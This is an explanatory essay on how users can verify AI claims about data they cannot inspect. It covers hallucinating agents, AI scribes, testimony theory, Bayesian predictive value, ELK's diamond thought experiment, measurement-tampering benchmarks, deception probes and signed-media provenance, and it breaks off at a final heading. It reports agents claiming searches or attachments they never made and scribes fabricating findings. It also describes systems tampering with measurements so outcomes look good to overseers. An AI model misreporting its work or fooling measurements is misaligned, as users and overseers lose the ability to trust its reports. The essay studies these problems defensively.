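# Verifying AI claims about data the user cannot see

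## Claims whose evidence only the machine has seen

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often report on data that the user cannot inspect. Medical software drafts a note from a recorded consultation, a phone app describes a photograph to a blind person, and an office assistant summarises a mailbox. The *record* of a claim is the data behind it, which the machine has, had or should have had: an image, a sound file, a sensor reading, a document or the output of other software. *Access* is the user's practical ability to inspect the record before having to act. A user without access has to judge the claim by other methods, which range from cryptographic signatures on the data to programs that compare a claim with its source.

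*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that tells its user, "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline".

The assistant is built on a *language model*, a program fitted to a very large body of text so that it produces a plausible continuation of the text it is given. A *vision-language model* takes images as well as text. Neither can open a mailbox by itself. To search one, the model makes a *tool call*, in which it writes a request, such as a search for messages from Alice, and separate software runs the search and returns the result as more text for the model to continue from. An *agent* is a model that works through a task in a series of such steps. In *retrieval*, software searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The model always writes the text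 that reaches the user, and it can write a fluent sentence about a mailbox whether or not any search took place.

*Hallucination* is the usual word for output that contradicts the record or has no basis in it. Basu sorts the hallucinations of agents into six types: a tool call that never happened, a wrong count, a wrong fact, an inference presented as a tool result, a false report that a search found nothing, and a citation of a source the agent never opened. *Fabrication* is a narrower term for a specific result that the system states as fact although the record does not contain it or nobody ever obtained it. The term implies nothing about intent.

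### What the sentence about Alice contains

The sentence looks like one claim. It contains at least four, and most of them can fail while the others hold.

First, the assistant must have searched the mailbox. Agents sometimes report things they have not done. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent told a new employee that the staff handbook was attached to its message, but its tool call included no attachment. An agent can also run the wrong search. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes an agent that answered questions about a simulated production line. Asked about faults at the bonding station, it queried the database for "BOND-1", a plausible name it had made up; the database called the station S4. The query returned zero rows, and the agent reported excellent quality, although the bonding station had the highest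 rate of fault reports on the line that week.

The search must also have returned three messages, and the description has to fit them. Both depend on what the tool returns and how the model reads it. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a set of tests for legal agents, separates errors in calling a tool from errors in reading its output, such as mistaking a 2018 case for a 2008 one. When a program searches a Gmail mailbox, it gets back only an identifier for each message and for its thread, according to Google's reference page *Method: users.messages.list*. The program must make another request to get the subject lines and text. An agent that skipped that request could count Alice's messages, but "about the deadline" would be a guess.

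A listener also naturally assumes that the messages found are all there are. The same Gmail search returns 100 messages by default and at most 500 at a time, with further pages on request. Its total is an estimate, and it has a separate setting for including spam and trash. An agent that asks for at most three messages will get at most three, however many Alice has sent. So it can be true that the search returned three messages but false that the user has only three from her.

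### From the world to the user

The same structure holds for a camera feed or a medical recording. Something happens, it leaves a record, a model receives the record or part of it, the model produces a statement, and a user reads the statement and acts:

world → record → model → statement → user

Each arrow is a place where the chain can break.

The data a model sees can misrepresent events. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the AI safety research group Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a thought experiment in which a diamond sits in a vault under several cameras, and someone tampers with the cameras so that the diamond only appears to stay where it is. A model could describe the footage flawlessly and the owner would still be wrong about the diamond. ARC is interested in a harder version, quoted on GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page, in which the model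 may have internal information that someone tampered with the camera, though nothing on camera shows it. The problem is to train the model to report that information.

When information is lost between the record and the model, the cause is usually mundane. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for the digitised archive of the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The archive held 4,772 matching documents for 1920, but the search tool fetched at most 20. The text it passed to the model began "Found 20 document(s)" and did not mention the limit. Jeffries then gave three other models the same text and a false answer, that the archive contained exactly 20 such documents, and asked whether the text supported the answer. All three accepted it. When the text disclosed that these were the first 20 of 4,772, all three rejected it. A checker who sees only what the model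 saw also lacks any information lost before that point.

The break between model and statement is what most people mean by hallucination. AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's note, are a well-documented example. During procurement, Ontario's purchasing agency gave vendors two simulated recordings and had medical professionals assess the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 9 of the 20 approved systems fabricated content, including "no masses found" where nobody in the recording had discussed masses, and that 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Two recordings are too few to give a reliable error rate. The vendors also produced their notes offline, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best attempt, which would make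 the systems look more accurate than they are.

In the last step, the statement reaches the user, who may misunderstand it or not read it. In Jeffries's experiment, one model working from the misleading text answered that "the search found 20 documents". This was literally correct and passed the grading. But the question was how many documents the archive has for 1920, and a user would believe the answer was 20. An example of output going unread comes from Axon's Draft One, which writes police reports from body-camera audio. Officers are supposed to correct its drafts, but an investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that on at least three occasions a software bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

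Real chains also branch, as when a vision-language agent reads an image itself and also calls a tool to analyse it. The agent's reading and the tool's output can disagree. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 cases in which the agent's own reading was right and the tool's output was wrong. In 43 of them, about 14%, the agent's answer became wrong after the tool call.

### Why the user cannot look

Users lack access for several quite different reasons, and a designer can remove only some of them.

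A blind person who asks about a photograph may own the file and have plenty of time but still be unable to inspect it, and no interface can change that. A designer can offer other sources, such as a description from a second system or a call to a sighted helper, but each gives the user another report to weigh. Blind users have their own habits for checking what they are told.

Sometimes rules prevent people from seeing the evidence. American patients have a right to see the notes in their medical record but typically cannot get the audio or the transcript, as the physician Majid Afshar explains in the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. A designer could add a button for opening them in a day, but whether patients may use it depends on the hospital, the vendor and the law. In other cases, the only barrier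 is the product's design. The police department of Frederick, Colorado, could not list which of its own reports officers had written with Axon's Draft One, because the software had no filter for them. EFF found that Axon tracked these reports internally and exported the list for the department.

Of the reasons users cannot see the evidence, deletion is the one designers control most. UCLA Health keeps the audio and transcript of an AI-scribed visit for 14 days, and Microsoft stores them for up to 90 days for its own scribe, according to the Oman Observer. Axon's Draft One does not save its first draft. An Axon product manager said this was "by design" and that the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. California's SB 524, however, requires police departments to keep the first AI draft, as EFF reported in December 2025. According to the California State Senate,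 they must keep it as long as the final report and identify the footage used to produce it. A judge can use the draft to tell the officer's words from the machine's, but needs the footage to check whether either is accurate.

Keeping every record is risky because health data attract hackers. Other records are never made. *Right to History* (2026) argues that the common software frameworks for agents leave no lasting, tamper-evident account of what an agent did, a gap that signed receipts for each tool call could fill.

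Reducing a long agent log to the relevant pages made checking faster in one study, but did not make it significantly more accurate. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 logs of web agents. The agents took an average of 12 steps and visited 5 pages, but only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the relevant pages and shows them with the agent's search filters still in place. In a study with 14 participants, checks that ended in a correct answer took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with an ordinary display of links. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants found the right one in 68% of trials with HANSEL and 61% without it, so they still failed in about a third of these trials with the evidence on screen. The difference in accuracy between the two displays was not significant.

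In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that the effort of checking a long research report lies in working out which passage is meant to support which sentence, what the system ignored and where the sources conflict, rather than in reading. A designer can do much of that work in advance by linking each claim to its supporting passage.

The remaining reason is lack of time. It is reasonable to spend two minutes finding out whether a museum membership pays for itself, which was one of the tasks in the HANSEL study, but someone about to step off a kerb does not have two minutes. When time is short, designers can shorten the check or move it earlier, and sometimes they can make the action easy to undo.

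### Claims that a user can test directly

People can check some AI claims using only what the AI produced. If an AI system writes a mathematical proof, a trained reader or a proof-checking program can go through it line by line. If it writes a program that sorts lists, the user can run it on a list and look at the result. Running a program tests only the inputs that somebody tries, and a valid proof may establish a slightly different theorem from the one the user wanted. But in both cases, the user doesn't have to rely on the AI's account of what happened.

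A reader can't tell from the note alone whether the doctor said "No masses found" or the software made it up, because the words would be the same either way.

Many claims fall somewhere in between. When an agent's tool calls can't be accessed, Basu proposes repeating what can be repeated, such as running a calculation again, or fetching a cited web page again and comparing. How much this establishes depends on what has changed since. A calculation gives the same result every time, but a web page may have a new version, and a mailbox gains and loses messages by the hour. If the claim is about a consultation, the check can't be repeated once the recording is gone.

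### Five questions

When a user cannot test a claim directly, the question "is it true?" is too broad to help much, because the claim depends on several steps and no single method checks them all. The question can be divided into five narrower ones.

- Authenticity: are the data genuine and unaltered? Alice's name on a message does not establish that Alice sent it.
- Receipt: did the data reach the model? The search has to have run, and its results have to have arrived.
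- Support: do the data, read fairly, back the claim? Three messages that mention a deadline in passing are not quite three messages about the deadline.
- Use: did the model's statement depend on the data? A model can cite a document that does back its claim and yet have produced the claim from its training, in which case it might have written the same thing had the document said the opposite.
- Omission: what did the report leave out that would have changed the user's mind?

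A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. In the Pilsudski archive, nothing suggests that the 20 documents were forged. The model received and listed them, and the text it had supported a count of 20. A user would discover the other 4,752 documents only by asking what was omitted.

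## When a report deserves belief without a check

People believe a station clock, or a colleague who says that a meeting has moved, without checking. Philosophers describe two ways in which such belief can be reasonable. A person can trust a reading because the instrument is reliable, or trust *testimony*, the word of a speaker who takes responsibility for it. An AI system's report comes from a machine but reads like something a person would say. Before believing it, a user should want a record of accuracy if the report is more like a reading, or somebody to hold responsible for errors if it is more like testimony.

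### Clocks and colleagues

The philosopher Ernest Sosa argued in 2006 that knowledge from testimony is a form of knowledge from instruments. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) summarises his conditions for justifiably believing an instrument. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some basis for assuming so, such as having seen it give good results or having heard from others that it works. The user does not have to understand how it works. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) quotes Sosa's example of the man in the street, who relies on satellite navigation and atomic watches with little idea of what they depend on. Sosa treats language as another such technology, in which a speaker's words are evidence because they vary with the facts, as the needle on a gauge does.

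Opponents of Sosa's view think it leaves out what is special about being told something. Freiman and Miller state the objection with an example in which Sam takes his daughter's temperature and reads 38.2°C. The manufacturer has vouched for the thermometer in general, but only Sam is responsible for the belief that this reading is her temperature. When Sam asks Penny whether the clinic is open and she says yes, she is responsible for that particular claim. How deep this difference is depends on an older dispute, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, over whether testimony is a basic source of justification or reduces to perception, memory and inference. If it reduces to them, Sam needs evidence that Penny is reliable, much as he does for the thermometer, and Sosa's view looks less strange.

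Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can testify. Bernard Williams thought in 1973 that a machine could assert things only in an impoverished sense, because it could not be insincere. If its output departs from its internal state, it has broken down, whereas a person may be lying. Philip Nickel and Billy Wheeler accepted the capacity for insincerity as the test, but argued that some machines pass it. For example, a call centre's recording may tell callers that they are third in line because the designers think that number will keep them waiting. Freiman and Miller find the test too strict, since it excludes an honest automated airport announcement that would count as an assertion if an employee read it out. They propose the term *quasi-testimony* for linguistic output that designers have made a machine produce in a way that sufficiently resembles testimony, and that conforms to a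 norm like the one that would govern a human speaker in the same context.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's output can justify a belief only when a person vouches for it, because nobody can hold a machine to account. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they take an assertion to be a commitment that the speaker can be called on to defend. They borrow his example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. Because the parrot does this reliably, a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, but the parrot has not made a judgment.

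Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also argues that present language models cannot assert, because assertion requires a kind of respect for the hearer, a disposition to get things right for them. Almotahari suggests that the models may be like reliable clocks, from which people learn things without anybody telling them. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that theories of instruments deal with needles and lights but neglect the content of sentences, while theories of testimony assume a human speaker. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs". Iizuka objects that nobody has yet said when such beliefs would be justified.

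Much of this dispute is about what to call the output. A user deciding whether to believe a report needs to know whether it is more likely to be true when somebody is accountable for it. It probably is, because people who expect blame for errors have a reason to prevent them, but that effect should show up in the system's accuracy record.

A record of accuracy in turn depends on people. No atomic clock ticks at a perfectly stable rate, so the International Bureau of Weights and Measures takes a weighted average of several and recalibrates those that drift too far. Freiman and Miller conclude that Sosa's perfectly reliable instrument is a fiction. Iizuka gives a good answer, which is that someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 believes that it is about 1:55, and the clock is reliable enough for that belief. But it stays reliable only while people maintain it. Likewise, an AI system's record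 of accuracy describes a particular version under particular conditions, and somebody has to notice when either changes.

### An AI that reads a gauge

Suppose a vision-language model reads a pressure gauge through a camera and writes "the pressure is 4.2 bar". The pressure moves the needle, as in any instrument, but the model then has to turn the needle's position into a sentence.

An example from Freiman and Miller fits this case fairly well. A constable wants to know how his wife is. He asks a paperboy, who asks a woman hanging out laundry, who asks a neighbour, who asks the wife, and the answer "She's fine" comes back along the same chain. The paperboy is responsible for passing the message on accurately, but not for whether it is true. The model is in the paperboy's position, except that there is no point in blaming it.

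The sentence about pressure can therefore be treated as an instrument reading, provided that the instrument is the gauge, the camera and the model together. A good record for the gauge alone is not enough. If the gauge is right 99% of the time and the model reads it correctly 95% of the time, and the two fail independently, both are right about 94% of the time. The sentence also looks the same whether the needle was sharp, blurred or out of the frame. Users can also ask the model questions that a gauge cannot answer, such as whether it is safe to open the valve. That answer is not a reading, so the system's record on readings is little evidence that it is right.

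Responsibility stays with whoever vouches for the combined system. According to Sparrow and Flenady, vouching for a machine does not always require fully explaining how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has observed it to be reliable over time. By that standard, Ontario had weak grounds for approving its AI scribes, which it tested on two simulated recordings. Sparrow and Flenady also claim that a machine's assertions, by themselves, give no reason for belief. But someone who has watched the parrot for a year has a reason to believe that something red is nearby when it squawks, whether or not anyone has vouched for it. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that the listener is then responsible for the inference. That is true, but the listener still needs to know how often the parrot is right.

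### Predictive value

A system can have an excellent record and still be wrong most of the time when it reports something. Suppose that a camera system catches 95% of intruders and raises a false report on only 2% of quiet nights. Intruders come on 1 night in 1,000. Over 100,000 nights, the expected results are:

| | Report | No report | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intruder | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Quiet night | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
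| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

The system reports an intruder on 2,093 nights and is right on 95 of them, about 4.5%. This share is the *predictive value* of the report: the proportion of reports of a given kind that are true in the setting where people use the system. Bayes' rule gives it directly:

P(intruder | report) = P(report | intruder) × P(intruder) / P(report)

= (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045

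The vertical bar means "given". The 95% in the vendor's brochure is the probability of a report given an intruder, but the owner who receives a report needs to know the probability of an intruder given that report.

The absence of a report deserves much more belief than a report does. Only 5 of the 97,907 nights without a report had an intruder, or about 1 in 20,000. The same camera's reports would be far more reliable somewhere with more crime. If intruders came on 1 night in 10, about 84% of its reports would be true.

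Catching the remaining 5% of intruders would raise the predictive value only to 4.8%, while cutting false reports from 2% of quiet nights to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. A second system could also help. If it had the same error rates, made its errors independently, and also reported an intruder, the probability would rise to about 69%. But independence is hard to achieve, because a fox that triggers a false report from one camera may well trigger one from the other, and two cameras that feed the same model share all of that model's mistakes.

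The error rates in the formula also depend on the setting. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) describes a detector for faults in sensor data. On synthetic data, it found 96.3% of events and raised 0.22 false alarms an hour. On events inserted into real recorded noise, it found 80.8% and raised 3.6 false alarms an hour. If a sensor channel has one real event a day, about 15% of the alarms would be true at the synthetic rates, but fewer than 1% would be true at the rates from real noise.

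Users also judge for themselves which statements to believe. Iizuka uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much this could help. If 60% of a system's statements are true and its user can tell true statements from false ones 90% of the time, then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%, of the statements the user believes are true. But Iizuka adds that nobody knows whether the cues people use to spot human error work on AI. If the user's judgment is no better than chance, only 60% of the statements they believe are true.

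Readers can filter out some kinds of error more easily than others. Freiman and Miller mention a driver whose card was charged $81 billion for a tank of petrol, which anyone could see was wrong. Someone reading a doctor's note would have no such clue that "no masses found" was invented.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to act on a report or check it first depends on how much harm the possible mistakes would do, so a report with a predictive value of 4.5% may be worth acting on, while one at 95% may still need checking.

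Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *F* the loss from acting on a false report (a false alarm), and *M* the loss from ignoring a true one (a miss). Correct responses count as zero loss. A user who acts without checking then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and a user who ignores the report has an expected loss of *p* × *M*. Without a check, the user does best to choose the option with the smaller expected loss.

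A perfect check removes both losses, because the user then acts if the report is true and ignores it if not. The only remaining cost is that of the check, *c*, including any harm from the delay. So checking pays when

*c* < the smaller of (1 − *p*) × *F* and *p* × *M*.

Take *p* = 0.3, a false alarm that costs 10 and a miss that costs 40. Acting has an expected loss of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and ignoring the report has one of 0.3 × 40 = 12. A user who could not check should act, although the report is probably false. A check is worth up to 7, since that is the loss it would save. The same costs give different answers for other probabilities:

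| Probability that the report is true | Loss from acting | Loss from ignoring | Most a check is worth |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.045 | 9.55 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 38 | 0.5 |

A check is worth most when the report has a 0.2 probability of being true, because the user would then be indifferent between acting on it and ignoring it. In general, this probability is *F* / (*F* + *M*). Near 0 or 1, the user already knows well enough what to do. The camera report, at 0.045, would be worth ignoring with these costs unless the owner could check it for less than 1.8. If a missed intruder cost 1,000, though, ignoring the report would have an expected loss of about 45, and a check would be worth up to 9.5.

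Real checks make mistakes. Suppose one confirms 90% of true reports but also 10% of false ones. With *p* = 0.3 and the original costs, a user who follows its result still loses 0.3 × 0.1 × 40 = 1.2 from misses and 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.7 from false alarms, so the check is worth 7 − 1.9 = 5.1. A check that confirms everything is worth nothing. The three models that Jeffries asked about the Pilsudski archive came close to this, since they read the same misleading text as the research assistant and all accepted the false answer.

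The rule is for deciding what a user should do when *p* is known, not for predicting how people respond to alarms in experiments. In practice, *p* is the hardest number to get. Users usually estimate it from earlier reports that somebody checked, so each check also helps them a little in judging the next report. The formula leaves out this benefit.

### From checked claims to unchecked ones

People often reason that a system has been right whenever they could check, so they may believe it when they can't. With its premises written out, the argument is:

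1. Somebody has checked a fair sample of the system's checkable claims.
2. Nearly all the claims in the sample were true.
3. So nearly all of the system's checkable claims are true.
4. The system is about as accurate on claims that nobody can check as on claims that somebody can.
5. So nearly all of its uncheckable claims are true.
6. This uncheckable claim is no more likely to be false than the others.
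7. So this claim is very probably true.

Premise 1 fails if the vendor chooses the sample, or can make several attempts and submit the best. The step to 3 needs a large sample, because a system that is wrong 3% of the time would still make a hundred correct claims in a row about once in 20 tries.

Premise 6, which is easy to overlook, requires the track record to be for the same kind of claim. The camera system gives the right answer on 98% of nights, but nearly all of those are quiet nights on which it reports nothing. When it reports an intruder, it is wrong 95% of the time, so the 98% figure doesn't apply to those reports.

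The argument depends mostly on premise 4, the transfer premise, which no number of checks on checkable claims can establish. The history of the thermometer, which Freiman and Miller take from the philosopher Hasok Chang, provides an example. Early thermometers that used different substances, such as water and mercury, agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but showed different temperatures in the same lukewarm bath. A user who could test them only at the two fixed points would have found their records identical and had no way to choose between them.

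Scientists adjusted the thermometers to agree, using background theory about what caused the discrepancies. An AI system poses a further difficulty because people train it on the very cases they can check.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the full version of ARC's diamond thought experiment, in which the transfer premise could fail completely. An AI system guards the vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge them by the predicted footage alone.

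Footage of a diamond on its pedestal looks good whether the system stopped a robber, replaced the diamond with a fake, or tampered with the camera. To predict the footage correctly in the last two cases, the predictor must somehow account for the swap or the tampering. Its computation then contains the information the owner wants, even though the footage doesn't show it.

More cameras would help. Christiano, Cotra and Xu recommend many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently complex plan might defeat them all. They also do not want the owner to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

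Engineers instead add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Engineers train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in harder ones.

Two different reporters would get a perfect score in that training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's conclusions into terms people use. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions. Their answers match whenever people can tell what happened. But if someone has fooled the camera in a way people cannot detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people labeling the training cases make any mistakes, the human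 simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

Better training data can penalize a reporter that simulates a typical human observer, but not one that simulates a thorough enough observer. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and labels the case with what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws a human could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody tampered with anything. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong in training, as it should. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred flaws gets it right, even though it would still fail on tampering that no human could understand.

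This is a worst-case argument. Christiano, Cotra and Xu reject a training method once they find one plausible situation in which it fails. They do not claim that training would produce a human simulator, only that it is not obvious which reporter would result. Their argument shows that a perfect record on checkable claims is equally consistent with two systems, one of which is useless for the claims the user cannot check, so belief in those claims needs some other support. It does not show that the transfer premise is false for any existing system.

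The problem can arise even in an AI that is not highly capable. If reviewers score an AI scribe's notes without hearing the recordings, training favours notes that look right to them. In a note about an examination, "No masses found" would score well whether or not the doctor said it.

The patient cannot check the note, but the hospital can, as long as the audio exists. It can pick visits at random and compare the notes with the recordings. If nothing in the system's input reveals which visits will be picked, the resulting record covers the claims that patients have to take on trust, and believing them no longer requires the transfer premise. The premise is still needed where nobody can find out the truth, as with the vault.

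### Looking for the answer inside the model

If the predictor's computation contains the information, researchers may be able to read it there without relying on the model's answer. As a model processes an input, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of activations, that researchers fit to predict some fact, such as whether a statement is true.

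*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the diamond problem into an experiment. In *measurement tampering*, a system manipulates several measurements at once so that a bad outcome looks good. In one of the paper's four datasets, the vault is a list in a short computer program and the diamond is an item on the list. Three measurements check whether the diamond is there: the greatest shine of any item, the greatest hardness of any item, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In some programs, a rock of equal hardness has replaced the diamond, and other lines of code falsify the shine and the description.

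The other datasets were rewritten texts, computer functions that might pass their tests while being wrong, and stories about an AI with a profit target and an auditor to satisfy. Each had a trusted set of easy cases, where the measurements always matched the truth, and an untrusted set, where they sometimes did not. Roger and colleagues could train the detector on the measurements in both sets but never gave it the true outcomes in the untrusted one. They then gave it pairs of cases in which every measurement was positive, one with a real good outcome and one with a fake, and counted how often it scored the real one higher, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

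On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. The paper's discussion of results describes all four as far from matching a detector trained on the true outcomes, but a summary table describes them as close. On the stories, the detector trained on the true outcomes was almost perfect, and no other technique came near it. The best of the others treated disagreement between measurements as a sign of a failed attempt at tampering. On the functions, the new techniques did worse than the baselines.

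For the stories, probes fitted only on the trusted cases scored well below 50%, so they tended to rate the fake outcomes above the real ones. Some feature was associated with success in the cases people understood but with tampering in the others. The datasets were artificial, the models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers built the discrepancies into the data instead of letting a model learn to tamper. Even so, the result bears directly on the transfer premise, because what held for the checkable examples was misleading about the rest.

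Other experiments have confirmed that a model's activations can contain a right answer when its output is wrong. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites 2024 work on "quirky" models in which probes recovered correct answers in this situation. It also describes newer methods that produce more than a single score. LatentQA and Activation Oracles train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activations, while *Split Personality Training* trains a second persona within the model itself, with direct access to the same internal states. A model may be better placed than an outside decoder to explain its own computation, and the paper cites some evidence for this. But a persona trained to report honestly is a reporter in the sense of the diamond problem, and good answers in training would not by themselves show which kind of reporter it was.

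*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studies knowledge that a model has but does not put into words by default. It tests ways of extracting this knowledge in a game where a second model, the auditor, has to guess the first model's secret. Some of the methods use internal states. The logit lens, for instance, shows which words the model would produce if its activations partway through were the final ones. The models and code are public, so researchers can compare methods on the same secrets. This is an advance on a thought experiment, although scoring the guesses depends on the researchers knowing each secret in advance.

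*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) looks for hidden knowledge in censored models, which are closer to ordinary use than models built to keep a secret. It first reproduces an earlier deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B, then fits probes to two Qwen3 models. The researchers chose these probes by comparing ten pairs of instructions, each with an honest and a deceptive version, at every layer. The best probes for the two models used different pairs and read the activations after layer 47 in the larger model and layer 20 in the smaller.

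Warnings from a probe chosen in this way have a predictive value, like any other report. If a model's answer contradicted its internal knowledge once in 1,000 times, about 4.5% of the warnings from a probe with the camera system's error rates would be correct. Roger and colleagues note that none of their techniques produces a calibrated probe, one whose scores can be read as probabilities, so a user could not put such a score into the rule for when to check. Fitting a probe also requires examples already known to be honest or deceptive, so anyone who applies it to a claim that nobody can check is relying on the transfer premise again, this time for the probe.

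## Proving where the data came from

Some methods protect data on their way to the model, rather than probing what the model knows. They let a user who never sees the record learn its *provenance*: where it came from, who has handled it and whether anyone has altered it. They mainly help verify authenticity and receipt, and nearly all of them use the same few cryptographic techniques.

### Hashes, signatures and shared keys

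A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string, called its hash. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one pixel of an image gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A hospital that keeps only the hash of a recording can therefore tell later whether a file is that recording. But comparing hashes won't detect a forgery if the forger has replaced both the file and the stored hash.

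A *digital signature* ties a hash to whoever holds a particular key. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Creating a valid signature requires the private key, but anyone with the public key can check it. A *certificate* is a signed statement by an authority that a public key belongs to, for example, a particular camera. The authority can later revoke the certificate.

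An HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) does a similar job with one secret key that both sides share. The sender computes a short code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. This is fast, but anyone who can check a code can also make one. If Alice and Bob share a key, Bob knows that a message with a valid code came from Alice because he did not write it himself. He cannot prove this to a judge, because he could have written the message and computed the code himself.

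### Cameras that sign their pictures

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for signed media. A file that follows it carries a manifest, a signed list of assertions about when and where someone made the image, for example, with what tools, and whether they used AI. A valid manifest means that nobody has tampered with the assertions and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, but C2PA states explicitly that it does not mean the assertions are true.

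Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel 10 phones add provenance credentials to every photo taken with their own camera app. In May, Canon (2026) began offering news organisations a system that issues certificates for two of its cameras and adds timestamps from a trusted source.

Nikon introduced C2PA signing on its Z6III camera in August 2025 to protect people in the imaging industry from falsified pictures. Eight days later it confirmed a flaw, and it suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack had got the camera to sign a picture from an uncertified camera. He later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane.

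Nikon invalidated every certificate it had issued, so honest early users lost the proof attached to their genuine pictures. A camera that never connected to Nikon's cloud service still had its certificate and could go on signing. The checking tools at the time did not look up revoked certificates unless the user told them to, so by default they still accepted the fake pug picture. With the lookup switched on, they rejected it. The weak points were a camera feature and the tools' default setting, and nobody had broken the cryptography.

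Apple (2026) has since moved the signing into the image sensor of the iPhone 18 Pro. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains how it works. Each sensor generates its own private key on the factory line and never releases it. In an opt-in mode, the sensor signs the raw pixels, along with the earliest time it could have captured them, before any software can process them. The phone's security chip signs the zoom and exposure settings. If the user asks for a viewable version, Apple's servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing and sign the result, which anyone can compare with the edited photo. Apple also uses an AI model, whose workings it keeps secret, to score how closely the raw data resemble the output of one of its sensors. It can revoke all the images from a sensor that drifts too far.

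Signing on the device is only as secure as the device. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, showed forged credentials from the Pixel camera app, which holds the highest security rating C2PA currently defines.

A missing credential is weak evidence that an image is fake, because provenance data are easy to lose. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that people can remove or forge the data. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* also warns of attacks that make real media look synthetic and synthetic media look real.

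When an AI assistant describes a signed photograph, the signature helps the user only if the software that gives the image to the model first checks the signature and passes on the result. Even then, the model can misdescribe the image, because the signature covers the pixels and not the description.

### Proving what a website sent

Most websites do not sign their pages, but they do use TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. At the start of a connection, the site proves its identity with a certificate, and the site and browser agree on temporary shared keys to authenticate everything they send. This assures the browser's user that the data came from the site, but a saved transcript cannot prove that to anyone else on its own, because the browser holds the same keys and could have written the site's half of the conversation.

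The TLSNotary and DECO protocols can prove where data came from without any help from the website. Both add a third party, the verifier, to the connection. The client (the program requesting the page) and the verifier each hold only a share of the keys, so the client cannot forge the site's replies on its own. In DECO, the client must commit to the data it received before the verifier hands over its share, so the client cannot change the data later. In TLSNotary, the client and the verifier jointly compute the client's side of the connection without learning each other's shares. The verifier can then act as a notary and sign a statement for others to check.

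The client can keep parts of the page private. DECO can also use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a user could prove that their bank's website showed a balance above €1,000 without disclosing the balance.

For an agent's report about a web page, this proof would be better evidence than fetching the page again, because it covers what the site sent at the time. However, it requires a verifier that does not collude with the client. If the company that runs the agent also runs the notary, the user has to trust that company for both the report and the proof. A site can also send different pages to different visitors, and the proof covers only what it sent to the agent.

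### Receipts for tool calls

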